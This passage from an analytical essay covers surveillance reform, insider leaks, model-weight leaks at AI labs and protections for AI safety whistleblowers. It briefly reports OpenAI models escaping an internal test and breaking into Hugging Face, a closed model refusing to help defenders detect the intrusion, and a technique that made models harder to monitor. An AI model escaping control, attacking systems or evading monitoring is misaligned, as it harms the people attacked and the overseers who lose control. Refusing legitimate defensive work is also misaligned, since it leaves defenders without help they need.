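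The number of Section 702 targets supports them. It rose from 129,080 in 2017 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, according to HSToday and the ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). By this measure, surveillance under Section 702 almost tripled in eight years. A target can be one person or a whole organisation, and the figures don't show how many messages the agencies collect from each.

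Reform arguably reduced the part of the programme that Americans had objected to most. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, still about 94% below the 2022 figure. ODNI attributes the fall to technical controls and caution among FBI staff. Goitein points out that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. But undercounting could explain a fall of this size only if it had grown enormously.

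Measuring the decline in FBI searches from the year to November 2021 would be misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* reports the bureau's estimate for that year as "fewer than 3,394,053" searches, but more than half of those came from a single hacking investigation, and the bureau later changed its counting method.

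A better reply to Tréguer is that some insiders never asked for less surveillance. Snowden said he wanted the public to decide. A legislature that openly debates a programme and then votes to keep it has largely met that demand, however many targets the programme has. The lapse in June suggests that the debate was real, because a majority for renewal was not guaranteed. None of this would satisfy someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong whatever voters want, and foreigners, who cannot vote for Congress, might reasonably be dissatisfied too.

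### What the polls measure

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they worry more that anti-terrorism policies go too far in restricting civil liberties or that they don't go far enough to protect the country.

| Date | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013 | 47% | 35% |
| September 2014 | 35% | 50% |
| December 2015 | 28% | 56% |

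Opinion turned sharply against the government after Snowden's first disclosures but had swung back by September 2014. Congress did not pass the USA FREEDOM Act until June 2015, so the act can't have caused the recovery. A much more likely explanation is the rise of the Islamic State, which filmed its murders of American hostages that summer.

Polls that asked specifically about surveillance don't show that reform restored trust either. In July 2013, 50% of Americans told Pew that they approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. By January 2014, after months of further news stories, 40% did. Obama announced changes to the phone-records programme that month. Of the people who had heard about his proposals, 73% thought they would make little difference to privacy.

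The 1970s look similar. According to the American National Election Studies, 36% of Americans in 1974 trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or always. By 1980, after the Church Committee, the new congressional intelligence committees and FISA, the share had fallen to 25%. Inflation and the hostage crisis in Iran probably had more to do with the decline than intelligence reform did, but the figures don't show that reform restored trust.

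Most people also stopped paying attention. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance powers were a mainstream topic. Later polls showing little concern may mean that people had forgotten about the issue rather than that they were satisfied.

### Insiders' trust is a different thing

Even a rise in public trust would reveal little about potential leakers, because voters judge a reform by what the government announces, while insiders can see whether their colleagues follow it. Thomas Tamm lost confidence in a system that most of the public believed was working. An insider might also trust a programme more than the public does, after watching lawyers reject improper searches every week.

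No published survey seems to have asked intelligence employees, before and after a reform, whether they consider their agencies' secrecy legitimate. The intelligence agencies stayed near the top of the Partnership for Public Service's rankings of large federal employers after 2013, but those rankings measure job satisfaction. Former officials told The Washington Post in late 2013 that morale at the NSA had dropped. They described a complaint that the president had not defended the staff strongly enough, which is almost the opposite of doubting the secrecy.

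The two kinds of reform might also work against each other. A declassified opinion may reassure an analyst that the agency obeys the courts, while training on reporting suspicious colleagues suggests that the agency doesn't trust the analyst. In Tyler's survey, soldiers' and police officers' sense of legitimacy depended partly on how their superiors treated them. If intelligence staff are similar, heavy monitoring could make the agency seem less legitimate to them, though it might still prevent leaks by making leaking harder.

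Counting leaks doesn't settle whether reform worked. The strict count of known principled leakers was three for 2004 to 2013, and a similar count for 2014 to 2023 would also reach three. The later group would include Winner; Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents on drone strikes; and Terry Albury, an FBI agent who leaked the bureau's rules on informants and surveillance.

That looks like no improvement, but the numbers are too small to tell. If the reforms had halved the true rate, from 3 known leakers a decade to 1.5, the chance of seeing three or more anyway would be:

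P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 0.19

So there would be about a one in five chance of missing a reform that prevented half of all principled leaks. The calculation also assumes that investigators caught the same share of leakers in both decades. They probably caught a larger share in the second, because the monitoring that followed Manning's leak made leakers easier to trace. That higher catch rate would hide a real fall in leaking.

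Changes of government add to the difficulty. The jump in leak referrals in 2017 coincided with Trump's arrival in office, though the surveillance laws had barely changed since 2015. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed in 2026 when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgage policy, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Support later partly recovered. The powers and safeguards were the same, but these legislators no longer trusted the person in charge. Insiders may well react to a change in leadership in the same way.

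## Openness advocates in AI labs and the leaking of model weights

AI companies also keep secrets, which no voter has authorised, even indirectly. The most valuable of these secrets are the weights of their best models. Many people in the industry think developers should publish weights more often, but it is much less clear how many think an employee may do so without permission. As of early December 2026, no one at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) is publicly known to have leaked weights on principle.

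### The case for publishing weights

Some advocates of openness share Theodore Hall's fear of a monopoly. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that it would be a catastrophe if a small number of companies controlled AI. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies made a milder version of the argument in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and wrote that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology in a few hands and create single points of failure. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed the letter.

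The signatories also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine an open one for flaws. They had an example from that same month, when some OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. Hugging Face has long campaigned for open models, but the episode is decent evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose developer can't turn them away.

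The argument about competition has the most obvious commercial appeal. A hospital or start-up with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Many signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips both to people who run open models and to companies that build closed ones.

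Researchers have a further reason to oppose secrecy, because science depends on publishing results so that others can check them. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much, because AI would become too powerful to give away. An employee who had joined because of the original promise might feel that the company had broken it, and that this weakened their own duty of confidentiality.

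An employee could accept all these arguments and still think a company may keep its own weights. The signatories asked the government to leave developers free to publish, which also leaves them free not to. OpenAI and Google both signed, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that their business still depends on closed models. Counting everyone who favours open weights would therefore greatly overstate how many insiders think withholding them is illegitimate, just as counting every scientist who worried about the atomic bomb would overstate how many thought its secrecy illegitimate. The employees most likely to reject a company's right to withhold weights are those who think nobody should have such a powerful technology to themselves, however responsibly they use it.

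### Misuse and irreversibility

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open letter, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He is concerned about models capable enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if necessary, but can do very little of this once other people have the weights. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

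The two sides disagree mainly about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The signatories think that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams will find more flaws than one. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building defences would take years even in the best case. Both could be right about different threats, because engineers can patch a software flaw within days but vaccinating the world takes far longer.

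Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to let the results settle the question. That seems the better approach when nobody knows who would benefit more, because a developer can still publish a model after testing it but can't take it back once it's out. If an employee leaks the weights before the tests are done, nobody else can decide to withhold them.

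Publishing weights is also only a partial remedy for concentrated power. Everyone gets the same file, but the owner of a large data centre can run thousands of copies of the model while a hobbyist struggles to run one. Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could download leaked American weights too, and would have far more computers to run them on than most other users.

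### Three releases against a developer's wishes

In October 2022 the start-up Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, over the objections of Stability AI, another start-up. Runway's researchers had helped develop the model with academics in Munich, and Stability AI had supplied the computing power. Stability AI had published earlier versions but was holding this one back, partly out of concern about illegal and harmful images. It asked Hugging Face, which hosted the files, to take them down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request the same day. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that his company had helped create the model and that the licence was open.

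Runway therefore had legitimate access and a good claim to the right to publish, so this was hardly a leak. It seems to have acted at least partly because of a dispute over who owned the model and deserved credit for it. If Stability AI was right about the danger, the release is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, since one willing partner was enough to make it happen. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then other people had copies, and the model remained available.

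Meta's LLaMA leaked from a much larger group of people with access. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the language model, and about a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who presumably had approved access or got the files from someone who did. The motive is also unknown.

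The senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA for fraud, spam and malware, but the examples they cited from its first three months were milder. People had used it to automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had taken down a chatbot built on it because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also questioned how much Meta minded the leak, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak may have made that decision easier, but LeCun already favoured openness.

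Miqu is the only one of the three models whose leaker has been even partly identified. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Early tests suggested that it was among the best models anyone could download. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

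"Over-enthusiastic" suggests someone who wanted to share a good model, but it is Mensch's description, not the employee's. Wanting to share a model is also different from thinking that Mistral had no right to keep it secret. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral did not appear to plan to have the files removed. Mensch joked on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution". A company might react very differently if its best current model leaked.

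RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites the LLaMA and Miqu leaks and counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers, Mistral had given Miqu to customers, and Runway was a partner in making Stable Diffusion. A developer therefore has to consider everyone who holds a copy, not only its own staff.

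### Later cases

Several later incidents look similar but involved either different motives or no loss of weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies, which looks like ordinary economic espionage. In April 2026 a group of users reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous to release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls this a leak in its headline, but using a model on its developer's computers is different from having its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

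In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the group behind the first attack as financially motivated. A few customers also had unfinished model weights exposed, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The attackers were outsiders, and the exposed weights were not a frontier lab's best model.

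The lack of a principled leak from a frontier lab is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A company might not notice a theft or might choose not to announce it, and the labs have held very valuable weights for only a few years. Suppose that 2,500 people across all the labs have had access to important weights for four years, which is purely a guess. If such a group leaked on average once every four years, the chance of seeing no leak so far would be:

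P(no leak) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

At the generous rate for American clearance holders, 1 in 5 million people a year, the same group would produce one principled leak every 2,000 years. Four years without a leak is consistent with either rate.

### How a weight leak compares with Hall's

Someone who leaks model weights gives away the finished product, whereas Hall gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb that its engineers still had to build.

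| | Hall's reports | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A description of a weapon | A complete, working model |
| Who gets it | One government | Anyone, if the leaker posts it online |
| What they still need | Plutonium, factories and years of engineering | Enough computing power, which they can rent |
| Whether anyone can take it back | No | No |

The computing power needed to run a leaked model is an obstacle for individuals, but a small one for companies and governments. A typical AI chip from 2023 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, not counting the extra memory needed to run it. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost $75 an hour. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut the number of chips to seven, usually with some loss of quality. Miqu had 70 billion weights,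 so at half a byte each it would take up 35 gigabytes, which would fit on a well-equipped home computer.

Someone with stolen weights pays only to run the model, which costs far less than training it. RAND gives a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

Hall also chose his recipient, Stalin's government, and trusted it. A leaker who posts weights online doesn't have to trust one government, but has to accept every possible user, including the criminals and dictators the leaker may fear most. According to Perrigo, users can sometimes remove a released model's guardrails, and it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy. A watermark like Miqu's may help identify where a copy came from, but it doesn't help anyone recover the copy.

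A leak of algorithmic insights is a closer parallel to Hall's reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses this term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. An engineer can often explain an insight in a short conversation, much as Hall could describe implosion in a few pages. The recipient still has to train a model, but may avoid years of dead ends, as Soviet physicists did.

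### How security standards treat insiders

RAND interviewed 32 experts on AI and security to define five levels of protection for model weights, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights. The table shows some of the measures that affect employees at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect employees |
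|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing insights only with teams that need them; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access to weights; approval by several people; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
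| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

The level 2 protections for weights do not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 or getting solidly to level 3. If so, many of them were only beginning to protect their weights from their own staff.

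RAND's examples of level 3 attackers include "disgruntled employees", but a principled leaker can like the job, the pay and the managers and still think the world should have the model. Monitoring that looks for resentment could miss such a person. Restricting access does not require guessing anyone's motives, and RAND recommends giving fewer people access to weights and making the weights harder to copy for those who still have access. The files are also large, which makes transfers easier to notice.

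Insights are harder to protect because they also exist in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one knowledgeable employee can be enough to leak an insight, and their experts worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too freely. The strictest measures in their framework resemble those at Los Alamos, where staff lived on a guarded site and censors read their mail. Hall first contacted the Soviets while on leave. A travel ban would have prevented that trip, but many AI researchers would refuse to work under one. The experts disagreed sharply about whether measures that reduced productivity so much were worthwhile.

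Whistleblower protection comes one level before intensive monitoring, which is sensible because protection costs little and employees may resent surveillance. But protection suits employees who have seen misconduct, and a lab that withholds its weights usually isn't breaking any rule, so an advocate of openness may have nothing to report.

Anthropic has changed its standard several times. In May 2025 it adopted ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards for models that might substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

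A two-person rule can greatly reduce the risk of a lone leaker. Suppose 100 people have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to leak in a given year. If any of them could act alone, the yearly risk would be about 1%. The chance that the group includes at least two willing people is about 0.005%, or 200 times lower. The real benefit is smaller because like-minded people find each other, as Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo did, and because a busy colleague may approve a request without much thought.

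Eight days before announcing these protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders". The term covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before claiming to meet it. The change mattered particularly for principled leaks, because getting access is one of the hardest steps for someone who believes the weights should be public, and these employees already have it.

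Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that standard in February, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. He says Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's security level 4. That recommendation is stricter than the 2025 standard, but it does not show that any company has reached the recommended level.

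### What raises and lowers the risk

AI employees can argue about policy in public far more freely than intelligence officers. On 28 July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. People who can criticize their industry openly have less need to leak. But signing took little courage, since the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter was not about openness. The letter is therefore weak evidence that an employee could safely campaign against their own company's decision to withhold a model.

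An AI researcher can also achieve more by resigning than an intelligence officer can, because the officer still has to keep the secret. The researcher can't legally take the weights, but can build another model and publish its weights. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix worked on LLaMA at Meta, left to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch, and published the weights of their first model in September 2023. People who care most about openness can join companies like Mistral, which probably leaves fewer of them at labs that withhold weights.

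Pay gives the remaining employees a lot to lose. Axios described Anthropic as heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. At that valuation, an employee with a hundred-thousandth of the company would own $10 million in shares. The risk of losing that and perhaps going to prison should deter most people. It would deter a committed leaker less. Ellsberg leaked even though he expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. The money might also make some employees more suspicious of the safety argument for secrecy, because a company that says it withholds a model's weights for safety also profits from being the model's only seller.

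The progress of open-weight models may matter more than any of this. According to Perrigo, many people in July 2026 thought open models were three to six months behind the closed OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. If that gap holds, leaking a closed model would give the world similar capabilities three to six months early, whereas Soviet spies probably saved their country two or three years. An employee who wants everyone to have a model as good as today's best can wait for open models to catch up, at far less risk.

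Waiting is less attractive when the secret is an unreleased model, because it may be much further ahead. An overall estimate can also hide a larger gap in a particular skill, such as finding security flaws. Researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Amodei argues that Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and he wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. If they succeeded, the gap could widen, and leaked American weights would be worth more.

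Restrictions on open-weight models would have a similar side effect. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. A ban that also covered American developers might keep dangerous capabilities from some attackers, but it would also remove the legal ways to publish a model. An employee who could not tolerate a monopoly would then have more reason to leak and fewer alternatives.

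## Employees who disclose safety concerns at AI labs

Some employees of AI labs object when their company withholds information about risk, such as a failed safety test or a gap in monitoring. Few want outsiders to have the model itself, and some want the company to guard its weights more closely. Their objection is much closer to Daniel Ellsberg's than to Theodore Hall's, because making the information public could resolve it.

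### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI backed down and let him keep the shares.

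This kind of promise, a non-disparagement agreement, stops a former employee from criticizing the company, for example by calling it reckless, even on the basis of what it has already published. An ordinary confidentiality agreement only stops them from revealing secrets, such as a test result. Kokotajlo escaped the non-disparagement restriction but still had a duty of confidentiality. He later told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI had faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was fit to publish.

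OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the same April for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident, he shared it with board members. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises his claim that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

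The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of brainstorming notes on safety that Aschenbrenner said he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier to get their comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared notes this way. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he was told that he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

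Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's version is right, Aschenbrenner is a poor example of someone who rejects secrecy. His main complaint was that the company protected its most important secrets poorly, which is the opposite of wanting to publish weights.

### The Right to Warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it, and that broad confidentiality agreements silence the people best placed to speak. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories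 was legal.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish it by taking away earned pay or shares.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stay protected.
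4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

In the fourth request, the signatories come close to asking for permission to leak, but they accept that people should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This is roughly Delmas's last-resort condition. The third request's exception for trade secrets covers model weights, so the letter does not support an employee who wants to publish them.

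OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline meets part of the second request, but the signatories had asked for someone independent to receive the concerns.

The letter disclosed no secrets. Its signatories publicly objected to the confidentiality rules, so anyone can identify them as doubting the secrecy without waiting for them to leak. Few other insiders can be identified this way. But 13 people who chose to sign an open letter are unlikely to be typical of everyone with the same doubts.

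### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three deny leaking, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

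The dispute grew out of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, so his job was to explain sensitive matters to outsiders. The two groups published a detailed report in late August, which revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the models had behaved.

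On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also explained on social media what the company had told each of them.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
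| Balesni | Testing models for misalignment; working with other companies to keep models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed, and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

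Korbak said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, a breach could have been an honest mistake about an unclear rule. An employee in Korbak's position could also have broken a clear rule in good faith, or said more than he should have. The published statements are consistent with all three possibilities.

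The researchers also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information, which raised concerns that a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made the model harder to monitor. They said they did not know who the source was, and that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. That is a plausible reason not to leak, but it does not prove that they didn't.

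The Information's article also shows that it can be hard to expose a company's conduct without revealing its technology. The public has an interest in knowing that a company has made its models harder to oversee. But explaining why they are harder to oversee may require describing some of the technique, which a competitor could learn from. A careful source would disclose the loss of oversight and leave out the engineering details.

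### What OpenAI says, and what it has not said

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations to host outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk to outside experts.

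OpenAI's statements did not identify the information, the recipients or the rules at issue. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was at least part of it. METR declined to comment.

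A company may have good reasons for saying so little. Describing a leaked secret can reveal it again, and accusing former employees in detail invites a lawsuit. But the silence leaves the remaining staff unsure what the three did wrong, which was the researchers' main complaint. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is left guessing where the line is.

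Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked the company to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a fireable offence.

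The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone passing on secrets would want the messages to vanish, but many people in security-minded jobs use the setting routinely. Redwood had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, so contact with one of its researchers was not suspicious in itself. If the messages are gone, nobody can use their contents to establish whether the three passed on secrets.

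The timing also proves little, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, and almost any who is fired will have raised one recently. The same difficulty arose in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied.

There is better evidence that OpenAI had ignored a warning. According to the Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees were right about the danger, and if the report is accurate, their colleagues learned that executives could put a release date ahead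 of a sound internal complaint.

Fear could discourage employees from leaking, while cynicism could make them more likely to leak. Watching a security guard walk a colleague out of the building, as Korbak says happened to him, makes people less willing to take risks, and some will stop talking to outsiders. It may also persuade others that internal channels are useless or dangerous, a belief that can lead people who consider secrecy illegitimate to leak. The researchers reported greater caution among their former colleagues, but nobody has measured either effect.

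### Whom the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who warns that a lawful AI system is about to hurt people can therefore lack legal protection.

California partly closed the gaps in whistleblower protection with SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models and took effect in January 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which negotiators were still working on in mid-November. The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive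 of 2019, which has covered breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in California | A bill | In force through national laws |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
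| What they can report | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague able to act | Federal agencies, Congress, or someone in the company able to act | The company or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances |

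SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports a flaw that will probably injure 40 people does not meet that test. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's wording, which American law has used for government employees for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe. They are advocates for whistleblowers, but they seem right on this point, since an employee can rarely know in advance how many people a flaw will hurt.

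SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects covered employees who report a violation. Someone who knows that a published safety report hides a failed test might therefore be protected for reporting it, even without predicting any deaths. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief directors every quarter. The monthly updates could help an employee tell whether a complaint was rejected or ignored.

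All three researchers dismissed in October worked on safety, so they probably count as employees covered by SB 53. But the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he talked to METR, he could not rely on those conversations alone. He would have to show that he had also warned a manager or an authority about a catastrophic danger and that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

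One provision of the federal bill closely fits Aschenbrenner's complaint. It would protect people who report a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology. That would cover an employee who warned that spies could steal a model's weights, but not one who posted the weights online.

Of the three, only the European rules can protect someone who goes to the press. Normally the person must report to a public authority first, and can go to the press only if the authority takes no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They can skip that step if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. Either way, the disclosure must concern a suspected breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks,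 so concealing one could qualify. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and an engineer in San Francisco can't safely assume that those laws apply.

### What companies promise

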